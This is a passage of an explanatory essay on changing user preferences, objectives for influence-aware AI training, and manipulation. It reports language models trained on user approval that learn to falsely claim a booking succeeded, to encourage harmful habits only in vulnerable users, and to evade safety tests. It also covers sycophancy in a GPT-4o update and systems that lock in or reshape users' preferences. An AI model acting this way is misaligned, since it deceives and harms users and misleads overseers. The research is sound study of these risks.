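| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good to participants at first, but after participants learned the outcome, their ratings of the chatbots differed by 1.06 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. The researchers had assigned the participants' requirements, so no participant actually ended up with an unsuitable television.

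This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings when users can't check what an assistant tells them. It is weaker evidence about inner conflict, because the customers wanted 8K resolution throughout and only lacked a fact. The chess player already knew at midnight that she would be tired in the morning. If she says the next day that the puzzles were a mistake, she may have learned nothing new and may just be favoring her plan.

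*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's judgements of chatbot conversations changed in daily life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations, then asked again when they opened a related email, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations rated both times, and fell in 32 of those 40. The average drop was 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This evidence is weak because the study tested five qualities and only trust changed significantly. The participants' explanations again point mostly to new information. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described to her, and then learned that it had been repealed.

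*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real conflict. The study assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. Some of the models sought a relationship with the user by sharing feelings and showing personal interest, and others kept their distance. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People who talked to these models were also sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points over the month, and this sadness grew faster than in the other group. The paper describes this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", and reports no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last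 week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the study ending.

A similar tension appears in Sharma, McCain and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study is observational, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may also reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else.

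Other researchers apply hindsight over much shorter or longer periods. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as hindsight. If she complains "I said YES or NO only", the method checks which words of the previous reply the model would have been less likely to write had it seen the complaint. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses language models to simulate chains of events in society that might follow from a model's advice. A complaint about format comes too early to show whether the advice was good, and a simulation is no more reliable than the model that produced it.

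### The case for the reflective self

Many people would say that the assistant should have helped the chess player get to bed. The argument for this can be set out in four premises:

1. She has two preferences about the same choice, and the assistant can act on only one of them.
2. She formed one of them with more thought and with more of her life in view.
3. A preference formed in this way is a better guide to what she really wants.
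4. An assistant should serve what she really wants.

The first premise is often false. The assistant could give her one puzzle and offer to save the rest for tomorrow, which would mostly satisfy both preferences.

The second fits the chess player well. But people usually make plans at some distance from the situation, and may leave out things that are obvious once they are in it.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which can be defended in two ways. One is to argue that reflection makes people's judgements more reliable. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people stated their preferences more consistently after thinking about trade-offs. Consistent statements are easier to learn from, but a person can be wrong about himself for years, like the man who kept blaming the food in restaurants when the noise was what bothered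 him.

The other defence, which follows Frankfurt, is that the addict identifies with his wish not to act on his craving, so this wish represents him in a way that the craving doesn't. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is only one more desire, and that being about other desires can't give it special authority. Franklin and colleagues think that higher-order preferences matter, but that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The chess player's vague wish to be less keen on chess, for example, is hardly a reason to keep puzzles from her.

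They also point out that idealised preferences, the ones a person would have if she were calm and fully informed, depend on a higher-order preference for being calm and informed. Some people feel instead that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. A developer who always favours calm reflection overrides these people's view of their own preferences before learning anything else about them.

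### Is there an error-free chooser inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a method that many behavioural economists use to work out what is good for people. The economist starts with a person's choices, removes the effects of mistakes, and treats what is left as that person's true preferences. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an error-free chooser inside each person, held back by a faulty psychology, and that there is no evidence one exists.

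A man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. He knows what both are like. Seeing the cake first makes him want it more, and this isn't an error in his reasoning. If we corrected all his mistakes, he might still prefer cake on some days and fruit on others, depending on which he saw first. We can't tell from his psychology which is his true preference.

System 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model looks a lot like this inner chooser. It correctly predicts how much it will gain from a visit and has a definite point at which it has had enough. A real viewer might say in the morning that she wants to watch five videos tonight, then say eight when she sits down to watch. If she watches nine, nobody can say whether one video was unwanted or four were.

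The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and colleagues that we can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right when the mistake is specific. The woman who bought the wrong television wanted 8K resolution and didn't get it, and we can say so without knowing her complete and consistent ranking of televisions. The reply is less helpful for the chess player, because it is unclear what mistake she made.

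A defender of the two-selves model could point instead to users who set time limits or delete their accounts after months of heavy use. These users themselves treat part of their behaviour as a problem, so the developer doesn't have to invent a better self for them. But if a user sets a limit on Sunday and switches it off on Monday, the developer still needs a reason to give Sunday's choice more weight.

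Another worry is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A developer who may dismiss a click as an impulse can dismiss any click he disapproves of, and the "reflective" user he serves may end up wanting whatever he thinks people should want. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that AI systems risk disempowering people by substituting their own value judgements, however well-intentioned.

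Libertarian paternalists, such as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reply that one can steer people without forcing them. As Franklin and colleagues summarise this view, influence is acceptable if it avoids coercion and material incentives and helps people pursue their own goals. By this standard, an assistant may ask "It's eleven, do you still want another puzzle?" but may not refuse to provide the puzzle. Libertarian paternalists add that some influence is unavoidable. An assistant either offers another puzzle automatically or waits for her to ask, and she will probably solve more puzzles if it offers them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the assistant to be neutral, but it doesn't answer Infante and colleagues, because the developer still has to decide which of her goals to steer her towards.

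### When the impulse is wiser

In January, after weeks of thought, a man decides to work every evening until his promotion review in April. He wants the higher salary for his family. He tells his assistant to turn down any request after six that isn't about work, and adds that he hates how easily he gets distracted. One evening in February, his fifteen-year-old daughter, who has barely spoken to him for months, asks if he knows how to make dumplings. He drops his spreadsheet and asks the assistant for a recipe.

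Most people would think he is right to make dumplings, although the case for the reflective self seems to favour refusing his request. He thought carefully about the plan, has a clear higher-order preference against distraction, and is making the request on a sudden impulse. But he has noticed something his plan didn't allow for, even if he couldn't have explained it at the time.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, discuss a similar case, in which someone works to support a family and the work begins to undermine that commitment. They propose limiting how much conflict an AI system may create between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. For this man, reducing the conflict could mean relaxing the work plan, since its purpose was to help his family. But a system could also reduce it by getting him to care less about his daughter's company, so their proposal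 needs further limits on how a system may change people.

They also suggest asking whether the person would endorse what happened when he looks back on it with his final preferences. In April, he may be glad about the dumplings if he gets the promotion, but he may blame that evening if he narrowly misses it. The decision was equally sensible either way, so his later verdict would partly reflect his luck.

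The assistant can't identify the wiser preference by which came first or took longer to form. Like his request for the recipe, a request for football highlights at the same hour would have been an impulse. The assistant could give him the recipe and remind him in one sentence that he had wanted to keep his evenings for work. He can ignore the reminder while his daughter chops the cabbage. If he asks for football highlights the next evening, the same reminder may be enough for him to return to his spreadsheet. Whether he could have authorised the assistant in January to refuse him in February, even if he protested, is a question about consent.

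## Preferences that change because of the system

A woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. So far, her case resembles that of the man who planned to work every evening until April. But suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise users' future satisfaction, and it scored higher in training when it soothed people's worries about their health than when it encouraged them to eat well. Suppose also that it has been soothing her worries for months, and that she now enjoys burgers without guilt.

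Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a case like this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show what happens when the independence assumption fails. The woman is truly satisfied, so the assistant has done well by her present preferences, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

### A model in which the person can change

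Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Its transitions have the form

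T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the outside situation at step t and a_t is the system's action. The reward parameter θ_t represents the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), so the same burger can score −5 by her January standards and +5 by her June standards. One action can change both s and θ. For example, ordering the burger puts food on her table and may also make her more relaxed about the next one.

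The parameter θ covers a person's tastes, beliefs and moods because current methods of learning rewards can't separate them. This breadth makes the model general, but it also means that θ changes when the woman learns that a sauce contains peanuts, even though her tastes stay the same.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of cognitive states she goes through over H steps:

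P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_(H−1) | π_noop)

The assistant has influenced the woman in this sense if it kept her worried when she would otherwise have stopped, but not if she would have stopped worrying at the same time without it. An objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that maximises it influences the person. The system doesn't have to intend the influence, which can be a side effect.

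A setting is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the system could bring about. Someone then has to decide whose evaluation counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

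| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. It is therefore unclear which preference the system should follow.

Suppose the system scores each action by Bob's preferences at the time, then adds up the scores. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, but every later one scores +100.

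| Number of steps | Total if it always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step on, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays.

Adding natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's points assumes that both use the same scale, so a higher total may not mean that Bob is happier or that the system has helped him. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in his original state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and in his changed state gives them 25 and 20. He prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, inaction totals 15 points, while influencing him twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences him, which he doesn't want in either state, because he scores both options higher once he has changed.

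A defender of adding up the scores could reply that natural Bob has understated his objection, and that he should score the first exposure far below −100 if it would lead to a hundred happy steps as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his scores in response, and the two would keep changing their scores to outweigh each other forever.

A simpler proposal is to make θ part of the state and use one reward function that depends on context. This works for Alice, who wants plain language in an emergency and jargon before an exam, because in either situation she would agree about what suits the other. Natural and influenced Bob, however, disagree about what suits each other's situations. A single function must still score the change from one to the other, and the obvious way to do this, using the preferences Bob has at the time, produces the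 totals above.

### Eight objectives

Most of the alternatives keep the sum Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) but change which θ they use. Real-time reward uses θ_t, the person at each step. Final reward uses θ_H, the person at the end, and initial reward uses θ_0, the person at the start. Over three steps, inaction scores 30 for Bob under all three. Constant exposure scores 100 under real-time reward, 300 under final reward and −300 under initial reward.

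Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What resembles it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to increase engagement | It rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | RLHF, if annotators judge a response after reading all of it | It rewards persuasion by any means, even within one step |
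| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Learning a user's reward function once, then training on long simulated conversations | It can stop her from changing, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have been at each step without the system | Research proposals for safer recommender systems | It ignores any better judgement the system helps her reach, and can still favour harmful influence |
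| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not influence her | Nothing in use; Carroll and colleagues propose it | It often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Recommender systems that predict the next click; RLHF, if each reply is one step | It still rewards influence that pays at once, and it plans badly |
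| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the developer chooses | Methods that try to remove users' biases from their choices | The developer may choose badly, and the system may push her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could produce | Nothing in use; Carroll and colleagues propose it | It often permits only inaction |

The column of similar methods is approximate. RLHF appears twice because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the annotator's opinion can change as she reads, and her final opinion determines the score. If each reply is a step, training optimizes only one step ahead. In both cases, an annotator usually judges the reply instead of the user, so the direct incentive is to influence the annotator. A flattering reply may then influence users too, but the model of one changing person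 doesn't show to what extent.

### Lock-in and the would-be poet

Initial reward can give the system a reason to stop Bob from changing. It looks like the safest choice because the people he might become have no say, so the system seems to have no reason to create them. But if the developer first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to pull him back if he ever drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that the system keeps a person in a cognitive state he would otherwise have left. Updating the reward model every month may not help, because Bob will report each time that he wants more of the same.

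A cooking game in which a player and a robot make soup together illustrates lock-in. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job she does. At first she cares only about plates. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep her from ever handling an onion, because she might come to enjoy it and deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she starts handling onions, because a player who likes onions enjoys three tasks per soup instead of one.

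Lock-in could also affect whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values shift through cultural drift, between generations and after abrupt changes in people's circumstances. A system that closely follows people's past preferences will fit their current values less and less.

Maximising initial reward may also lead someone to lose the preferences that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and gives it −10 points at every step. An assistant that maximises initial reward will keep encouraging him even though his preferences have changed completely, because it still scores his life by his original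 ambition.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit observed that some desires depend on their own persistence and others don't. A boy who wants a train set for his next birthday usually wants it only if he will still like trains by then. But if Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it, his ambition still matters after he loses it. An assistant that gives up on poetry because he has come to dislike it has still acted against what he wanted.

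Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from no particular moment in it. Derek can judge his whole life when he is young and again when he is old, but each time he does so with the desires he has then. An assistant has the same difficulty, since any score it assigns to Derek's whole life has to come from one of these evaluations or from some way of combining them.

### How far ahead the system plans

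Influencing Bob increases the system's reward only from the third step, so a developer could train the system to maximize reward over at most two steps. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, such as wearing down someone's confidence in their judgement.

Optimizing only one step ahead doesn't rule out influence that works immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less, which reduces later clicks. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose the headline, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to learn how to make users form a habit.

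A system's incentive to influence its users' preferences can appear and then disappear as its planning horizon grows. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, earns 9 in the third, and earns one point less in each step after that. The system can't stop once it has started. Influence beats inaction only if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive for influence at either.

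Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies when the person has only two possible cognitive states, nothing happens at random, the number of situations is finite and the change is irreversible. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run. If

r̄(after the change, by the changed person's scores) > best r̄ without the change, by the original person's scores

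then for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. The reason is that reaching the changed state costs a limited amount, while the advantage afterwards keeps accumulating.

Suppose the woman who came to prefer her assistant's emails to her own abrupt ones has changed her taste permanently. The best drafts might earn an average of 7 points under her old taste and 7.1 under her new one, while her irritation during the change loses the assistant 50 points. The assistant would make up that loss after 500 more emails, so an advantage too small for anyone to notice in a single email is enough to favor changing her taste.

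The theorem shows that satisfying the preferences people have at each moment is not a neutral aim for a system that operates for years. It doesn't show that the change in her preferences is bad, since she may be glad of it. It also doesn't show that a real training process would find the policy, or how long the horizon has to be.

Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it picked the one it predicted would keep the user watching longest over the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of the system's own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually behave as if it planned the whole session. The same could happen with an assistant that is rewarded in training when users return the day after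 a reply.

### Is inaction a sensible baseline?

In this model, whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Researchers have compared a recommender system's feed with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. Whether they find influence can depend on which baseline they use. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

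Inaction is even harder to define for an assistant, because someone has asked it something. Suppose a woman writes that she will stop taking her blood-pressure tablets because a neighbour told her they are addictive. By this definition, the assistant has influenced her if it explains that the neighbour is wrong and she keeps taking them, but not if it says nothing and she stops. Yet people consult an assistant partly to have their minds changed when they are mistaken.

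A silent assistant also differs from no assistant, because without one she might have asked a pharmacist. Carroll and colleagues describe their baseline both as taking no action and as the system not existing, and in her case the two could leave her with different beliefs.

The starting point of the comparison also matters. If it is today, the woman's preference for polished email drafts is her natural state, and an assistant that revives her old style is influencing her. If it is six months ago, before she used the assistant, her old style is natural and the polished drafts were the influence.

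Carroll and colleagues defend inaction as a baseline for theoretical analysis, and say that developers should be especially cautious where they can't define it. This is reasonable as long as the baseline is used only to measure influence. If it is also used to decide what an assistant may do, the assistant's silence needs a justification too, and there isn't a good one in the case of the woman with the tablets.

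### Should every possible self have a veto?

ParetoUD uses the baseline in this second way. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every cognitive state θ the system could produce rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ. ParetoUD picks a passing policy such that any other passing policy with a higher EU_θ for some θ has a lower EU_θ for another.

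ParetoUD works well in a case where Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both, like the present Taylor, think staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career, while an outright ban on influence would leave Taylor stuck over a longer interaction.

ParetoUD does not require weighing one self's 25 points against another's 5. It rules out any action that would leave any of a person's selves worse off than inaction would. Where real-time reward chose an action that both versions of a person disliked, ParetoUD would choose inaction.

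However, the selves can veto only actions, not inaction. Influenced Bob scores three steps of inaction at −300, but his objection has no effect because inaction always passes a comparison with itself. Most people won't mind this in Bob's case, but they may mind it in the case of the woman with the tablets. If some reachable version of her distrusts doctors so much that she would resent being corrected, the assistant has to stay silent.

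The reachable selves include some that only a badly behaved system would create. If an assistant became persuasive enough to draw a student into a cult that despises mathematics, the cult member would count as a reachable self and could veto help with algebra, even if the assistant never used that power. Under this rule, the more capable an assistant is of harm, the less it is permitted to help, however well it behaves.

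The veto also applies regardless of how much each self would gain or lose. One self who would lose a single point can block a policy from which each of the others would gain a hundred. This happens because the rule does not compare scores between selves, and it explains much of the rule's caution.

A narrower rule would count only the person's views before and after a change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed such a test in 2022 for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. He asks whether the person would call the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a generalisation of this test. Under the narrower rule, the imaginary cult member has no say in the algebra lesson. Conspiracy theories still fail because natural Bob objects to them, although they would pass a test based only on the views of Bob's later self.

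The narrower test is easier to meet, but it can still rule out good advice. The woman with the tablets may not want a correction until she has heard it. She might accept a more general description, such as "tell me if I have my facts wrong", but that leaves open whether accepting it amounts to advance consent.

### Does every objective fail?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They give clear examples of the risk of influence, but their evidence for excessive caution is weaker. In a table of optimal behaviour in five examples, they mark what they consider desirable and undesirable. They mark nothing as undesirable for constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, though they find one of ParetoUD's recommendations hard to assess. They consider these two objectives too cautious because they often recommend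 doing nothing, and because services such as teaching and therapy are largely meant to change people.

The examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users or rule out a better ninth objective. One candidate is the proposal in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) to take a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. For Bob, let w be the weight on his influenced self. Each step of exposure then scores 200w − 100 and each step of inaction scores 10 − 110w, so exposure scores higher when w is above about 0.35. Carroll and colleagues ask where such weights would come from, and warn that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision might keep abandoning her own plans.

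Another of the paper's examples shows why the weights are a problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10, but when energised she rates them +100 and −100 respectively. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Anyone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana but doesn't want Bob to see conspiracy theories must be relying on something that isn't in the table.

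Unlike the eight separate failures, this argument applies to every objective of this kind, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. But a developer can still use more information. Bob comes to believe false things, whereas Diana already knows what exercise does for her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that it couldn't gain by deceiving her. That would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but somebody would still have to decide that false beliefs matter here and a low mood doesn't.

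Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis and looked for the missing information. Kanwal and Tran, who want to regulate how AI systems steer the development of preferences, agree that alignment has no definite target until someone says which changing preferences count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a developer has to find out why a person's moral judgements changed. If she thought longer and became better informed, training should give her later answers more weight. If her answers merely fluctuate, the developer should use a method that tolerates noise. If she skipped half the information the second time, it may be right to ignore the change. The developer cannot distinguish these cases from the two sets of answers alone.

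Developers sometimes influence people's answers on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's comparisons fit the formula that will later interpret them. One such formula assumes that people prefer the clip in which a robot earns more reward, and another assumes that they prefer the clip in which it comes closer to the best it could have done. The paper treats the underlying reward as fixed, so an annotator can learn to apply one of these rules without wanting anything new. But Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the learning method extracts from her, so by their definition her θ may have changed.

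The model also leaves out people's opinions about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences and argue that they matter even when someone is happy with the result. A man may be glad to develop a taste for opera by going to performances but object to developing it through subliminal messages. R_θ scores an action and the situation it leads to, but not the step from one cognitive state to another, so it can't represent his view directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward function to cover such steps.

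With this extension, the woman with health problems could have told her assistant in January that it may change her mind by giving her evidence, but not by making her feel better about ignoring evidence. If her blood tests improved in March, the assistant could tell her so, and she might reasonably decide to have a burger. If they didn't improve, it could still order the burger when she insisted, but it couldn't tell her there was nothing to worry about.

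## Manipulation and the reward for users' approval

If the woman's assistant shows her a good blood test result and she then orders a burger, it has given her a reason to order it. If it soothes her until she stops asking about her health, many people would say it has manipulated her. Roughly, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have proposed several more exact tests, and whether some common assistant behaviours count as manipulation depends on which test is used.

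### Four accounts of manipulation

One way to judge influence is by whether it works through the person's reasoning. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) treats influence as acceptable unless something makes it wrong, and uses rational persuasion as its standard example of acceptable influence. The ways of bypassing reason it describes include burying relevant facts under irrelevant ones and repeating a statement until it seems true.

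On another account, influence is manipulative if it exploits a weakness, such as fear, loneliness or a wish to fit in. This explains why the same words can manipulate one person but not another. A contented tenant may take "Most people your age have bought a house by now" as small talk, while an anxious one may feel cruelly pressured by it.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) write in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the most influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Someone who knows that a salesman wants to change her mind can be on her guard, but she can neither resist nor consent to an attempt she hasn't noticed. Sometimes only the method is hidden, as when a person knows that a video feed is meant to keep her watching but doesn't know how it does so. One problem with this account, which Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the victim of a guilt trip often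 knows exactly what is going on.

On the fourth account, manipulators don't care whether what they convey is true or gives the other person a good reason. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* draws a related distinction between liars, who keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Michael Klenk applies a similar idea to manipulation, which he describes as careless influence. This account suits machines because we can apply it without knowing whether they have motives, by asking whether the system would have given the same reply if the reply had been false.

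### Persuasion, teaching and flattery

A man tells his assistant that he may cancel his subscription. If the assistant lists the paid features he used last month and adds that the free version has most of them, that is persuasion, whatever he decides. It could instead write that it will be sad to lose him after all they have been through. He can see the message's purpose, so it isn't hidden influence. But it would probably be manipulation under the other three accounts, because it tries to make him feel guilty and gives him no good reason to keep paying.

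An assistant helping a girl learn Spanish repeats the words she forgets, at intervals it doesn't tell her about. Under two of the accounts, ordinary teaching like this would seem to count as manipulation, because the method is hidden and repetition works on her memory more than on her reasoning. An assistant that kept calling one brand of car seat "the safest" would also be using repetition, but the girl asked to learn these words, and her assistant repeats them because they are correct. The fourth account best captures this difference.

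Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a man shares the first chapter of his novel and the assistant calls it gripping. If he only wanted encouragement after a long day, the compliment does little harm. But suppose he says he will leave his job if the chapter is good enough to sell, and the assistant calls it gripping because such replies tend to please people. He relies on the praise as evidence, and the assistant has manipulated him. He may enjoy the praise equally in both cases, so a thumbs-up wouldn't distinguish them.

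Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an assistant's general tendency to please users by agreeing with them, flattering them and avoiding challenging them, even when independent judgement would help them more. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. When people rated more and less sycophantic chatbots, the ratings differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 for excitement, so an excited tone is a weak sign of sycophancy. Sycophancy isn't always manipulation, because a user may openly ask for uncritical encouragement.

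### How approval can select for manipulation

Manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error. At first the assistant admits the failure 99 times out of 100 and falsely claims success once. Users give a thumbs-up to 20% of the admissions and 90% of the false claims.

Suppose a developer uses the thumbs-up rate as the reward and sets the penalty for straying from the starting model at β = 0.1. By the formula for balancing reward against that penalty, training multiplies the odds of a false claim by e^((0.9 − 0.2)/0.1), or about 1,100. This raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 11 to 1, so the trained assistant makes the false claim about 92% of the time. The users reasonably rated what they could see, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the ticket exists.

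Whether this counts as manipulation may depend on how we define intent. Under the definition Franklin and colleagues use, a manipulative system intentionally and covertly acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human". They judge intent by behaviour. To act intentionally, the system must have other actions available, recognise the outcome, predict that its action will lead to it, and gain from it. Claiming success at random would be a malfunction, but if the booking assistant did so only when users couldn't check, it would look more like a strategy, even though the developer never asked for one.

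### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in four settings by training small language models on the approval of users simulated by other language models.

| Setting | What tended to win approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage the urge |
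| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree even with extreme views |

The main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had already received safety training and rarely behaved this way at first, but it learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

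In a further experiment, only some of the simulated clients approved when the therapy chatbot encouraged a drug habit, since many real people would not. These clients' background notes suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other clients' notes suggested independence. Even when only 2% of clients were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

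Training can teach a model to single out such a small group because doing so raises its average reward. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and score a harmful reply +1 and a sensible reply −1, while everyone else does the opposite. A model that treats everyone alike does best by always being sensible, which averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A model that can tell the users apart can average 1 by giving harmful replies to the vulnerable users and sensible ones to everyone else. A developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement in satisfaction.

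Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training set. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which made it look safer than it was. The other remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to discourage people from booking instead. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the targeting, since the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as it had before training.

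These experiments are two years old, and their models were far weaker than current ones. A bigger limitation is that the researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority would be enough for a model to learn to target them. That is a fair reply if the model can recognise those people, but real ratings are noisier than simulated ones, and developers combine them with other signals. Either could keep a model from learning to target so small a group.

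### The GPT-4o rollback

Some evidence about real ratings comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for this update, then withdrew it after release. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to trust the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups was likely to do well on it. This made the trial a poor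 check on that part of the model's training.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI later wrote, as an early assessment, that these changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The episode therefore doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings. The shift towards sycophancy was also general, and OpenAI's account gives no sign that the model singled out vulnerable users.

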